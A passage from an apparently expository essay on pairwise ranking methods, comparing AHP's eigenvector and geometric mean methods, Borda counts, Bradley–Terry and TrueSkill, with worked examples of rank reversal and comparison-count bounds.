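| Extra galley | loss | – | win | win | tie | win | +2 |
| Room table | loss | loss | – | win | tie | win | 0 |
| Trash removal | tie | loss | loss | – | win | win | 0 |
| Trash storage | loss | tie | tie | loss | – | win | −1 |
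| Interface | tie | loss | loss | loss | loss | – | −4 |

The Borda order follows the last column, with the room table and trash removal tied for third. The geometric mean method ties them too. If "more important" is coded as K, each win multiplies an option's row product by K and each loss divides it by K, so the product is K raised to the power of wins minus losses. The order is therefore the same for any K above 1.

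The eigenvector method breaks the tie, and which capability comes out ahead depends on K:

| Capability | Eigenvector, K = 2 | Geometric mean, K = 2 | Eigenvector, K = 6 | Geometric mean, K = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra toilet | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Extra galley | 0.202 | 0.203 | 0.241 | 0.249 |
| Room table | 0.162 | 0.161 | 0.147 | 0.137 |
| Trash removal | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
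| Trash storage | 0.139 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Interface | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.050 | 0.041 |

With NASA's code of 2, trash removal ranks just ahead of the room table, but with a code of 6 the order is reversed. Mazurek and Calvo find that the switch happens between 3 and 4, although the astronauts' answers stay the same.

### Why the eigenvector method breaks the tie

The room table and trash removal both lost to the galley and beat the interface, so only three contests can separate them. Trash removal tied with the toilet, which beat the table, and beat trash storage, which tied with the table. Those results put trash removal two points ahead in the Borda count, but the table won their direct contest and made up both points, so their scores are equal.

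The eigenvector method multiplies each judgement by the rival's weight before adding the results, so a win over a higher-weighted rival adds more. The table's win over trash removal adds more than trash removal's win over trash storage, because trash storage has a lower weight than trash removal. But trash removal's tie with the toilet adds the toilet's full weight, while the table's loss to the toilet adds only 1/K of it.

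Without the galley and the interface, the contributions sum to 0.753 for trash removal and 0.742 for the table when K is 2. When K is 6, every win counts six times, so the table's better win outweighs the tie with the toilet, and the sums become 1.111 for the table and 1.017 for trash removal.

In AHP's defence, the switch happens only where Saaty would reject the matrix. The consistency ratio is 0.08 when K is 2, but it rises to about 0.2 when K is 3 and 0.35 when K is 4. However, this means that whether the astronauts' answers pass Saaty's test depends on K, which the astronauts didn't choose. Their answers contain the same contradiction whatever K is, because the toilet beat the galley, the galley beat the table and the table beat trash removal, yet trash removal tied with the toilet.

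Mazurek and Calvo call NASA's choice of 2 arbitrary and recommend the geometric mean method for such data. Their example covers only six of the 20 capabilities, so it doesn't show that NASA's full ranking would have changed.

### The geometric mean as a Borda count

The Borda count and the geometric mean method agree in this example because, as Saari proves, the geometric mean method is the Borda count applied to the logarithms of the judgements. The average of the logarithms along an option's row is the logarithm of the row's geometric mean, so sorting by either gives the same ranking.

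Any result about how the Borda count treats margins therefore also applies to how the geometric mean method treats ratios. Saari illustrates this by adding a balanced cycle to consistent judgements of four options, A to D, in the ratios 5 : 3 : 2 : 1. The cycle multiplies the judgements of A over C, C over D and D over A by 3, so the judge rates A as 7.5 times as good as C, C as 6 times as good as D, and A as only 5/3 times as good as D. The geometric mean method still returns 5 : 3 : 2 : 1.

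The eigenvector method gives about 5 : 2.2 : 2 : 1. B has lost more than a quarter of its weight relative to the others, even though the judge's answers about B fit the original ratios perfectly. The cycle makes A look three times too good against C and three times too bad against D. The geometric mean method multiplies these errors, and 3 times 1/3 is 1, so they cancel. The eigenvector method adds them, which gives 3⅓ instead of the 2 that two accurate judgements would contribute. A, C and D all gain from this, so B, which is outside the cycle, loses weight relative to them. If the cycle multiplied the judgements by 4 instead of 3, C would overtake B.

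With three options, the only possible cycle includes all three, so they gain equally from it and the two methods always agree. Saari concludes that with four or more options, the eigenvector generally gives incorrect weights. That conclusion depends on treating the cycle as an error, which Risse disputed for elections.

The difference between adding and multiplying almost disappears when the judgements are close to 1. For a factor of 1.1, the sum of 1.1 and 1/1.1 is 2.009, barely above 2. Tran (2012) turns this into a theorem in *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank*. The theorem concerns the weights found by raising every judgement to a power k, calculating the eigenvector, and raising its entries to the power 1/k to restore the original scale. As k approaches zero, these weights approach those of the geometric mean method. As k grows without limit, they usually approach those of a third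 method, the tropical eigenvector, which is built around the cycle with the largest average logarithm.

Changing NASA's code from 2 to 6 is the same operation with k at about 2.6. Whether this counts against the eigenvector method depends on what the judge said. A judge who says "twice as good" has given a ratio, which has no unit to rescale, so there is a good reason to leave k at 1. Tran makes this point in an earlier paper and concludes that the eigenvector method wasn't designed for data on an additive scale. The astronauts said only "more important", so their answers give no reason to prefer one value of k over another.

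### How far apart can the rankings be?

Tran's *Pairwise Ranking* (2011) also proves that the eigenvector and geometric mean methods can disagree completely. For any two rankings of the same four or more options, even exact opposites, there is a comparison matrix for which the eigenvector method gives one ranking and the geometric mean method gives the other.

The eigenvector and geometric mean methods can rank options differently even when the consistency ratio is low. Suppose four options have equal geometric means but take part in cycles of different strengths. If the cycles are weak, the eigenvector method ranks the options by how strongly each is involved in them. We can then give the options slightly different geometric means, in any order we like, without changing the eigenvector ranking. The matrix can be as close to consistent as we want, but all the weights are then nearly equal,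 so neither ranking deserves much confidence. In general, when a matrix is almost consistent, the methods can disagree only about options that are almost tied.

Saaty and G. Hu defended the eigenvector in 1998 with examples in which two methods give similar weights for every matrix in a hierarchy but rank the options differently overall, because small differences on each criterion can add up. They argued that only the eigenvector captures indirect comparisons properly, so people should use no other method for ranking. Their examples show that the choice of method matters even when the weights look alike, but not which ranking is correct. The case for the eigenvector therefore still depends on Saaty's argument about long chains of comparisons.

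### Turning votes into ratios

AHP can also take votes as its input. *Voting Theory and Pairwise Comparison Matrices* (2016), a short paper for a symposium on AHP, divides the number of voters who prefer one option by the number who prefer the other. If 13 voters prefer Y to X and 8 prefer X to Y, the matrix entry for Y over X is 13/8. This works only if voters are not unanimous on any pair, since a unanimous vote would make the ratio zero or infinite. The paper reports that in numerical experiments the eigenvector method gives almost the same results as the Borda count.

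"Almost" matters when some victories are lopsided. Take 100 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
| --- | --- |
| 38 | A, B, C |
| 10 | A, C, B |
| 45 | B, A, C |
| 7 | B, C, A |

B beats A by 52 to 48 and C by 90 to 10, for 142 Borda points. A beats C by 93 to 7, for a total of 141. B is both the Borda winner and the Condorcet winner, but AHP gives A a weight of 0.496 and B only 0.460, with a consistency ratio of just 0.02. A's three extra votes against C add only three Borda points, but they make A's vote ratio against C more than 13, compared with 9 for B. Ratios exaggerate differences between landslides, so three votes in a landslide can outweigh a majority in the contest between the two leading options.

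### Why a Bradley–Terry fit can match the Borda order

If every pair of options has been compared equally often, fitting the Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood ranks the options in the same order as the Borda count, even though the model treats the votes as chance events.

To see why, suppose that each pair has met n times and that option i has a fitted strength aᵢ. (Finite strengths exist as long as no option or group of options won every contest against the rest.) The fit makes each option's expected wins equal to its actual wins, Wᵢ:

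Wᵢ = Σ n aᵢ/(aᵢ + aⱼ), summed over all the other options j.

Suppose that A is stronger than B. A is then more likely than B to beat any third option, and more likely than not to beat B. Both options play every opponent n times, so A's expected total of wins is higher than B's, and A's actual total must be higher too. If the two strengths are equal, so are the totals. Ranking by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking by total wins.

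When the comparisons come from voters' rankings, an option's total wins equal its Borda points. A Bradley–Terry fit to Saari's 33-voter profile therefore puts X first, as the Borda count does. The fit gives X a 56 per cent chance of being preferred to Y, although only 16 of the 33 voters (48 per cent) preferred X to Y.

The argument also works if a tie counts as half a win for each side. In the astronauts' data, the room table and trash removal then have 2½ wins each, and so equal strengths. The forecasting benchmark *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) ranks models by their average win rate over 100 tasks, also counting ties as half-wins. This is a Borda count with tasks as the voters, and a Bradley–Terry fit would give the same order.

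Two ways of fitting the same model can produce different rankings. The geometric mean method, applied to ratios of votes, also estimates Bradley–Terry scores, but by least squares on the log odds. In the 100-voter example it puts A first, while maximum likelihood puts B first. If the votes fitted the model perfectly, both methods would give the same scores.

### Why TrueSkill need not match

TrueSkill differs from a Bradley–Terry fit partly because it models performances as normally distributed. In a Bradley–Terry fit, an extra win counts the same against any opponent. Under the normal model, results against much stronger or much weaker opponents influence the fit more than results against equals.

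This is enough to break the astronauts' tie again. Trash removal and the table both faced the toilet and trash storage, and trash removal did half a win better against each, but the table beat trash removal. These differences balance exactly in a Bradley–Terry fit. In a Thurstone fit with ties counted as half-wins, trash removal's two advantages count for slightly more because they came against options further away on the scale, so trash removal finishes ahead by a margin too small to matter.

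The order of the games can have a larger effect. TrueSkill gave three players different ratings after a three-game cycle in which each won once and lost once, whereas the order doesn't affect the Borda count or the Bradley–Terry model. TrueSkill also assumes that skill drifts, so recent results count for more. With its usual settings, once the uncertainty in a player's rating has levelled off, an old result loses roughly 1 per cent of its influence with each further game. Giving recent results more weight makes sense for players who improve, but not for a fixed set of essays or projects compared in an arbitrary order.

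### How often do the methods disagree in practice?

Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Better than Average*, measured how much ranking methods disagreed on language systems from before the current generation of models. They collected 296 sets of results from machine translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue, scored using 18 automatic measures of quality. In each set, every system had a score on every test item. They ranked the systems by mean score. They also treated each item as a contest that the higher-scoring system won, and applied Bradley–Terry, Elo and TrueSkill to those contests.

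| Methods | Pairs of systems in a different order | Sets with a different top system | Sets with a different top three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean and Bradley–Terry | 9% | 40% | 49% |
| Bradley–Terry and Elo | 16% | 38% | 75% |
| Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill | 18% | 53% | 72% |
| Elo and TrueSkill | 18% | 45% | 71% |

The mean and Bradley–Terry naturally disagree somewhat, because the mean depends on the size of each difference and Bradley–Terry only on its direction. Larger test sets reduced this disagreement, but not below roughly 10 per cent. More surprisingly, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill disagreed on twice as many pairs as the mean and Bradley–Terry did, although they estimate much the same thing from the same contests.

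Peyrard and colleagues ran TrueSkill and Elo with default settings and leave open why the results differ. A likely cause is that both systems update their ratings after each comparison. Some test sets had thousands of items, so the final ratings would mostly reflect the last ones. If so, the results show the danger of using a system built for players whose skill changes on data that don't change, and are weak evidence about the effect of normal noise.

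*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison and found closer agreement. Twenty language models each attempted every question from four 30-question mathematics competitions 80 times. The researchers ranked the models with 72 methods, including voting rules and paired-comparison models, and compared each ranking with the order of the models' average accuracy.

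Agreement was measured with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. With no ties, a tau of 0.9 means that the two rankings order 5 per cent of pairs differently. Depending on the competition, the average tau was 0.93 to 0.95, and 19 to 34 methods reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly. Borda, Bradley–Terry and TrueSkill are not among the methods listed as falling below 0.85. The lowest scores, from 0.68 to 0.79, came mainly from a few voting rules, such as versions of Nanson's, and from methods that weight questions unequally.

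Some of this agreement follows from marking answers right or wrong. Suppose two models answer the same questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 40. They tie whenever both are right or both are wrong, so the first model's wins minus its losses must be 10. For any set of models marked this way, the margin between two models is the difference in their scores, so the margins add up like distances along a line and have no cyclic part for the methods to disagree about. This is not guaranteed when judges compare essays or candidates directly.

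Even here, a Bradley–Terry fit that ignores ties can rank models differently from their accuracy. In an example from Hariri and colleagues, three models answer eight questions. Only the second and third models get two of the questions right, only the first gets another three right, and only the first and second get the remaining three right. The first model therefore has six right answers, the second five and the third two. But the first model loses to the third twice, and the second never does. A fit to the decisive contests alone gives the second model a strength about 3 per cent higher than the first's. The proof that Bradley–Terry rankings follow total wins no longer applies, because some pairs have met more often than others once ties are excluded. Counting each tie as half a win for each model restores the order of accuracy.

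Hariri and colleagues also repeated the ranking with only one attempt at each question. The best method for each competition then had an average tau of 0.78 to 0.86 with the accuracy ranking from all 80 attempts. Most methods agreed more closely with that ranking when they used the full data, so the luck of a single attempt changed the rankings more than the choice between most methods did.

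## What happens when an option is added, removed or copied?

A shortlist can change after people have judged the options on it, as when a supplier sends a late bid, a candidate withdraws or a new player joins a league. A rank reversal occurs if the change switches the order of two options that were on the list both before and after it.

The best-known example comes from Belton and Gear (1983), in *On a short-coming of Saaty's method of analytic hierarchies*. A judge uses AHP to compare three options on three equally important criteria, and the judgements are perfectly consistent. B comes first. Then somebody adds an exact copy of B:

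| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Priority before | Priority after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 9 | 8 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Copy of B | 9 | 1 | 9 | – | 0.29 |

The judge hasn't changed any answer about A and B, but A now leads. The table uses the distributive mode, in which the priorities on each criterion sum to one. The ratings on criterion 1 originally add up to 11, so each point is worth 1/11. The copy raises the total to 20, so a point loses 45 per cent of its value. On criterion 2, where A is strong, the total rises only from 11 to 12, and a point loses 8 per cent. The copy therefore reduces the value of a point most on the criteria where B does well.

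Adding an option that isn't a copy can also change the ranking. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) gives an example with two equally important criteria. A rates 1 and 3 on them and B rates 3 and 1, so they tie. C rates 2 and 1, which is worse than B on the first criterion and equal on the second. Adding C puts A ahead of B by 0.38 to 0.35. With only one criterion and consistent judgements, a new option can't change the order of the existing ones, because all their priorities shrink by the same proportion.

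Triantaphyllou and Mann explain in *Some Critical Issues in Making Decisions with Pairwise Comparisons* that Belton and Gear proposed dividing the priorities on each criterion by the largest one. The ideal mode does this. B then leads A by 2.11 to 2.00, and adding a copy of B doesn't change these scores because the best rating on each criterion stays the same.

The ideal mode can still reverse the order when a new option sets a new best. Suppose D rates 18, 1 and 1. B's score on criterion 1 falls from 1 to 1/2, while A's falls only from 1/9 to 1/18. A now leads with 1.94, followed by B with 1.61 and D with 1.22. D is 18 times as good as A on criterion 1, which is outside Saaty's verbal scale, but smaller ratios can also reverse the order. If A rates 1, 3 and 8 and B rates 3, 1 and 9, B leads by 2.33 to 2.22. Adding an option that rates 9, 1 and 1 puts A ahead of B by 2.00 to 1.67.

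Saaty and colleagues avoid this by keeping the best ratings from the original list as a permanent reference and letting later options score above 1. In the example with D, B stays ahead of A by 2.11 to 2.00, but D scores 2.22 and wins. If D had been on the list from the start, A would have won and D would have been far behind. Fixing the reference preserves the order of the existing options but makes the winner depend on which options were listed first.

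### What does a criterion's weight mean?

Dyer (1990), in *Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, argued that AHP's rankings are arbitrary because the method lets judges weight the criteria without considering the options. A statement such as "location is four times as important as size" has no definite meaning until we know how much of each the judge has in mind.

Schoner illustrates this with three houses whose true values, in a common unit, we already know:

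| House | Location | Size | Condition | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 5 | 5 | 30 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 1 | 15 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 8 | 30 |

Location is worth four times as much as size in house A, but size is worth two and a half times as much as location in house B. Neither ratio measures the importance of location in general.

Suppose only houses A and B are for sale. Their locations are worth 24 in total, their sizes 15 and their conditions 6. If the judge weights the criteria in these proportions, AHP correctly rates A as worth twice as much as B. If the judge keeps these weights when house C comes on the market, AHP rates A as worth only 1.53 times as much as B and ranks C below A, although A and C are equally valuable. Adding C changes the totals to 44, 17 and 14, and weights in those proportions give the right answer again.

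The weights therefore have to change with the list, even if the judge's opinion of every house stays the same. Schoner calls them scaling factors, which convert priorities on different criteria into a common unit. Wedley and Wijnmalen (2004) give the same diagnosis in *Explaining and Rectifying AHP Reversals*. Adding an option changes the unit on each criterion, so a judge who keeps the old weights applies them to the wrong units.

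AHP also allows judges to rate each option separately against fixed standards, such as "excellent" or "fair", so that adding an option can't change the order of the others. But Kang and Stam, in *PAHAP*, report Dyer's objection that the ranking is still arbitrary if the judge chose the weights without considering those standards. Rank reversal is therefore a symptom of a deeper problem with how the weights are chosen, and preventing it doesn't guarantee a correct ranking.

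Harker and Vargas (1990) defended AHP in *Reply to "Remarks on the Analytic Hierarchy Process" by J. S. Dyer*. According to Zalkind's *Justified and Unjustified Rank Reversal in Decision Aid Methodologies* (2008), they argued that multiattribute utility theory, the main rival approach, also permits rank reversals. Zalkind adds that a later author appears to accept that one version of that theory avoids rank reversals.

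Harker and Vargas, quoted by Schoner, also say that ordinary AHP assumes that the weights of the criteria don't depend on the options. If they do, the judge should use Saaty's supermatrix. The judge also says how much each criterion matters for each option, and the method finds weights and priorities that fit together. A criterion's weight becomes its average importance across the options, with better options counting for more. For the houses, this gives the correct values. Kang and Stam cite later work showing that the supermatrix doesn't prevent every reversal.

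Schoner replies that ordinary AHP would have almost no use under this requirement. Location, size and condition would have to make up the same proportions of every house's value, so a single criterion would be enough to rank the houses. This seems right, and it means that Harker and Vargas concede most of Dyer's point. Saaty, quoted by Kang and Stam, answers that departing from the axioms of utility theory doesn't by itself make AHP arbitrary. But the house example doesn't rely on those axioms, only on the assumption that a house's value is the sum of the values of its features.

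### Can a rank reversal be legitimate?

Both sides agree that a new option can give a judge a good reason to change their mind. Zalkind quotes an example from the decision theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant chooses salmon over steak, partly because the kitchen might ruin the steak. The waiter then mentions that the restaurant also serves frog's legs and snails. The diner detests both but switches to steak, because only good restaurants are likely to serve them.

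Saaty argues in *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory* that reversals can also be reasonable when the new option reveals nothing about the old ones. A woman in a small town slightly prefers hat A to hat B. When the shop assistant finds a second hat A, she buys B to avoid meeting someone in the same hat. Saaty gives style a weight of 0.4 and rareness 0.6. A leads by 0.60 to 0.40 before the second hat appears, and B leads by about 0.51 to 0.25 afterwards.

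The woman's choice is sensible, but the example doesn't support the distributive mode. In Saaty's numbers, she first judges the hats equally rare and later judges B six times as rare as A. With those new answers, the ideal mode would also put B first. Schoner similarly argues that if scarcity matters, it should be one of the criteria. Saaty and colleagues object that a criterion for the number of copies would make each option's rating depend on the other options, but Saaty's own calculation for the hats uses such a criterion.

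Zalkind proposes a useful test, in which the judge can revise every answer after the new option appears. If the answers change, a reversal in the ranking may be justified. If none change and the ranking still reverses, the method caused the reversal, as in Belton and Gear's example.

It makes sense to account for scarcity when the options will be used together, but not when choosing one means rejecting the rest. A defender of the distributive mode could say that it accounts for scarcity automatically, so the judge doesn't have to. Saaty mentions a company that values Jack above Susan only because Jack has computer skills. Once it hires John, who has them too, Susan becomes the more valuable employee. This is reasonable if they will work together. Kang and Stam consider two applicants for one job who are equally good with computers. The company will hire only one of them, so one applicant's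 skill doesn't make the other's less useful, but the distributive mode still divides the credit for computer skills between them.

Even when scarcity does matter, the distributive mode is a poor measure of it, because copying an option can *improve* its rank. Take two equally important criteria and three options:

| Option | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Priority before | Priority after copying X |
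| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 2 | 4 | 0.291 | 0.220 |
| Y | 1 | 5 | 0.295 | 0.217 |
| Z | 8 | 1 | 0.414 | 0.343 |

Copying X has made it less scarce, yet X now ranks above Y. The copy dilutes criterion 2, where Y beats X, more than it dilutes criterion 1. The gaps are tiny, but a method that penalised common options would never shift them in X's favour.

Saaty's evidence from marketing has a similar problem. Product A has better quality than product B but a less attractive price, and A leads by 0.54 to 0.46. Saaty adds product C, which matches A's quality but is only half as attractive on price. B then leads by 0.38 to 0.34, and Saaty explains that A now looks overpriced, even though C costs more than A. Earlier in the same paper, Saaty describes the opposite effect, in which shops make a $300 product look like better value by introducing a similar one for $1,000.

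In *Rank, Normalization and Idealization in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2003), Saaty recommends the ideal mode when the criteria don't depend on the options, and the distributive mode when they do. *Some Comments on Saaty's AHP* also argues that rank reversal doesn't invalidate the method but makes it necessary to identify the situations the method suits. A rule for choosing between the modes is better than using one everywhere, but the examples above suggest that the distributive mode can go wrong even where scarcity matters.

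Saaty has also advised removing options that score within 10 per cent of another, according to Triantaphyllou and Mann. This won't prevent reversals like the one in Schoner's first example, where C is not a near copy of anything. In another of Schoner's examples, someone who prefers tennis to golf adds hiking to the list. If hiking and tennis get the same ratings for enjoyment and exercise, golf may come first, although the person would choose either of the others over golf. Hiking and tennis are different activities, so there's no good reason to leave one out.

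### Remedies for AHP

The most direct remedy is to ask questions that fix the unit. In the *linking pin* method, the judge chooses one option as a reference and compares its value on different criteria. For example, house A's location might be worth four times as much as its size, and its condition the same as its size. If A scores 1 on every criterion, the weights for location, size and condition are 4, 1 and 1, and A's total is 6. B's location is worth a fifth of A's, its size twice as much and its condition a fifth, so B's total is 0.8 + 2 + 0.2 = 3. Adding house C, whose total is 6, doesn't change the totals for A and B. The judge needs new weights only if house A is removed.

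*Referenced AHP* instead asks the judge to compare the total value of all the options on each criterion, as in the calculation for the houses above. This also gives correct results, but the judge must answer again whenever the list changes. Kang and Stam warn that the questions in both methods are harder to understand. That is a drawback, since much of AHP's appeal is its simplicity, but judges can't give meaningful weights by answering a question that has no definite meaning, even if it is easy.

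Dyer's own remedy is to measure the weights and the scores over the same range. For each criterion, the judge considers how much a move from the bottom of the range to the top is worth. This prevents rank reversals and gives the same ranking as an ordinary additive value function if the judge is consistent. Saaty objects that this method loses essential information about the judge's preferences.

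Another approach raises each priority to the power of its criterion's weight, then multiplies the results instead of adding them. Changing the unit on a criterion then multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the order stays the same. In Belton and Gear's example, the products of the ratings are 72 for A and 81 for B, whatever other options are on the list. Saaty and colleagues object that multiplying gives wrong answers when the quantities should be added. Suppose one project earns 9 million in one market and 1 million in another, a second earns 4 million in each, and a third earns 1 million and 9 million. The second earns the least in total but ranks first, because its product is 16 and the others' are 9. This objection is strong for money but weaker for criteria on which a very bad score should count heavily against an option.

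Kang and Stam's own method, PAHAP, applies ordinary AHP to each pair of options as if no others existed, then combines the results. In Belton and Gear's example, B beats A by 0.51 to 0.49 whether or not there is a copy of B. Kang and Stam's guarantee against reversals holds only if the judgements meet certain consistency conditions. Because PAHAP decides each pair separately, the pairwise results can also form a cycle, which is the problem behind Arrow's theorem. If three equally important criteria rate A, B and C as 9:3:1, 1:9:3 and 3:1:9, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 0.53 to 0.47.

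Removing a criterion can also reverse the order, even when all the options tie on it. In an example Wedley and Wijnmalen take from J. S. Finan and W. J. Hurley, two main criteria have weights of 0.55 and 0.45, and each has subcriteria. Option 2 leads option 1 by 0.523 to 0.477. The options tie on a subcriterion that makes up 60 per cent of the first main criterion. If we delete that subcriterion and scale up the others to fill the gap, option 1 leads by 0.51 to 0.49. The first main criterion keeps its full weight although most of its content is gone. Reducing its weight from 0.55 to 0.22 keeps option 2 ahead. Saaty and colleagues, on the other side of the debate, also attribute the reversal to the rescaling, and they recommend leaving the tied criterion in place.

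### Copies and withdrawals in a Borda count

A copy usually hurts the original in distributive AHP, but it can help the original in a Borda count. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins by 60 points to 40. Now add B′, a slightly worse near-copy of B that every voter ranks immediately below B. B then beats A by 140 points to 120.

| Voters | Ranking | Points for A | Points for B | Points for B′ |
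| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | A, B, B′ | 120 | 60 | 0 |
| 40 | B, B′, A | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Total | | 120 | 140 | 40 |

B now wins, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Each of B's supporters places B two steps above A, because B′ is in between, while each of A's supporters places A only one step above B. With one such copy, B needs just over a third of the voters to win, and with two, just over a quarter.

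The effect depends on the voters agreeing that B′ is worse than B. If each group is evenly divided on which is better, B and B′ get 90 points each and A wins with 120. Majority voting elects A in either case, because A beats both B and B′ by 60 to 40. Nanson's rule also elects A, because it removes B′ for scoring below average and then compares A with B.

Maskin argues that an option ranked between two others is evidence of a wider gap between them. The argument fails here, since B′ comes between B and A on 40 ballots only because it resembles B.

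Removing an option can have an equally large effect. Saari constructs a set of margins in which dropping the last of four options reverses the order of the other three. The table shows each option's margin against the option at the top of the column.

| | A | B | C | D | Total | Total without D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | – | +11 | −2 | −11 | −2 | +9 |
| B | −11 | – | +11 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
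| C | +2 | −11 | – | +15 | +6 | −9 |
| D | +11 | −2 | −15 | – | −6 | – |

With all four options, the order is C, B, A, D. Without D, it is A, B, C.

Saari built these margins from two parts. The first places the options on a line, with C at 3, B at 2, A at 1 and D at 0. The second is a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 12. While all four options are present, the cycle cancels out in the totals. Removing D takes away a defeat of 12 from A and a win of 12 from C, and the rest of the cycle then favours A over C by enough to reverse the order.

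Saari proves that removing an option can't change the Borda order of the others if the margins have no cyclic part, and attributes all such reversals to cycles. This is correct in Saari's technical sense, but the word "cycle" can mislead, because margins can have a cyclic part even when the majorities don't form a cycle. In the example with B′, every voter has a coherent ranking and the majorities put A first, B second and B′ third. The margins still have a cyclic part of 33⅓, because B's margin of 100 over B′ is far too large to fit with A's margins of 20 over each.

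The geometric mean method has the same weakness on a single criterion when the judgements are inconsistent, because it ranks options by a Borda count of the judgements' logarithms.

### When does a newcomer change the ratings of others?

A new player's results in a rating system may be real evidence about the existing players. Suppose A and B have each won 5 of their 10 games against each other. A newcomer then loses 8 of 10 games to A but only 5 of 10 to B. A Bradley–Terry fit now ranks A above B, which is a reasonable inference if each player has a single level of skill.

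The existing players' strengths in a Bradley–Terry fit don't change when a newcomer plays only one of them, because adjusting the newcomer's strength is enough to match the new results exactly. The existing players' order also stays the same if comparisons are balanced and each of them wins the same number of games against the newcomer, because their win totals then rise equally.

TrueSkill behaves differently because it starts every newcomer at a skill mean of 25. In the earlier example, the established player who lost to a newcomer dropped only from 30 to 29.89, but that is enough to fall behind a rival who stayed at 29.95 without playing. Players who haven't faced the newcomer keep their ratings at least until they next play, except in TrueSkill Through Time.

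Both models can give misleading results when skill isn't a single quantity. If we treat the votes about A, B and B′ as the results of 100 games for each pair, a Bradley–Terry fit gives B a 58 per cent chance of beating A, although A won 60 of their 100 games. The model gives each option only one strength, so it can't match both B's 100 wins over B′ and their equal results against A, and the fit falls between the two.

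A copy can change the ranking in games with competing styles too. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in 60 games out of 100, so all three are tied. If another player with C's style joins and splits its games with C evenly, B has 160 wins, the two C-style players have 150 each and A has 140. B moves to the top because C's style, which B usually beats, has become more common.

Cao and Zhao (2025), in *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, tested how adding a model affects ratings of language models. Eleven models debated in pairs over the answers to 50 exam questions, with one defending the official answer and the other arguing for an alternative. They then added a twelfth model, which they had made by training one of the eleven on the questions. The original eleven stayed in the same order under both TrueSkill and Bradley–Terry.

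Cao and Zhao conclude that TrueSkill is more stable, because the top model's score moved only from 492.0 to 489.4, while its Bradley–Terry score moved from 1,963 to 1,981. But the original scores span about 210 points under TrueSkill and 948 under Bradley–Terry, so the two changes can't be compared directly. The other ten models' Bradley–Terry scores also rose, by 23 to 28 points, so most of the movement was a shift shared by all the models. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any prediction.

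The lead of the top model over the second is a fairer comparison:

| Method | Lead before | Lead after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TrueSkill | 23.9 | 21.2 | −11% |
| Bradley–Terry | 82 | 77 | −6% |

By this measure, Bradley–Terry was slightly more stable. The test included only one newcomer, so it is too small to show that either method is better in general.

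## How many comparisons are needed, and what if some pairs are never compared?

With n options there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so NASA's list of 20 capabilities has 190. An AHP judge compares every pair once for each criterion, so five criteria would take 950 comparisons. A voter who ranks all 20 options covers all 190 pairs at once, but *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2010) cites an estimate that most people can rank only five to nine.

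If the answers never contradict each other, most of the comparisons are unnecessary. A judge who puts A above B and B above C doesn't need to compare A with C. The judge can build the ranking one option at a time, comparing each new option with the middle of the list so far, then with the middle of the half where it belongs, until its place is found. This takes at most 69 comparisons for 20 options. For n options, the number grows roughly in proportion to n log n, while the number of possible pairs grows roughly in proportion to n². No method can guarantee the right order of 20 options with fewer than 62 comparisons, because there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders and no comparison is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those that remain.

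Ratios need even fewer comparisons, because consistent ratios can be multiplied to work out the missing ones. Nineteen AHP judgements can determine the weights of 20 options, as long as they link all the options. *Incomplete pairwise comparison matrices and their applications* (Csató and Bozóki, 2026) also describes the best–worst method, in which the judge names the best and worst options and compares everything else with those two.

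| Options | Every pair | Sorting, at most | Best–worst method | Enough to link all options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 190 | 69 | 37 | 19 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 573 | 197 | 99 |

These savings depend on accurate answers. In the sorting method, one mistake sends an option to the wrong half of the list, and it is then compared only with other options in that half.

Extra comparisons let errors average out, but accuracy also depends on which pairs are compared. Suppose each comparison measures the difference between two options with an independent error of variance 1. If 19 comparisons link 20 options in a chain, the errors add up, and the estimated difference between the two ends has a variance of 19. If the 19 comparisons instead set every option against the same reference option, the estimated difference between any two of the others has a variance of 2. Comparing every pair once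 takes 190 comparisons and reduces the variance to 0.1 for any two options. *Rank Centrality* (2017) similarly finds that when comparisons record only wins and losses, the number required depends on the pattern of pairs, and that comparing each option with a random selection of others is close to the best possible.

### When the schedule distorts the totals

Suppose that A beats B by 1, B beats C by 1, B beats D by 2 and C beats D by 1, and that A never meets C or D. Adding up the margins gives B a total of +2, A +1, C 0 and D −3. B comes first, although it lost to A, because it also beat two weaker opponents that A never met.

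Averaging the margins would put A first here, but averages can mislead too. If B and C had not met, C's average would be 1, from its one win over D, and B's would be ½. C would finish ahead of B, even though B beat D by a larger margin than C did.

Jiang and colleagues' method, HodgeRank, looks for scores whose differences match the margins as closely as possible. It minimises

Σ wᵢⱼ (sᵢ − sⱼ − mᵢⱼ)²,

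where sᵢ is the score of option i, mᵢⱼ is the average margin of i over j, and wᵢⱼ is the number of judges who compared them. The sum includes only pairs that somebody compared. In our example, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for A, B, C and D match all four margins exactly, so A comes first.

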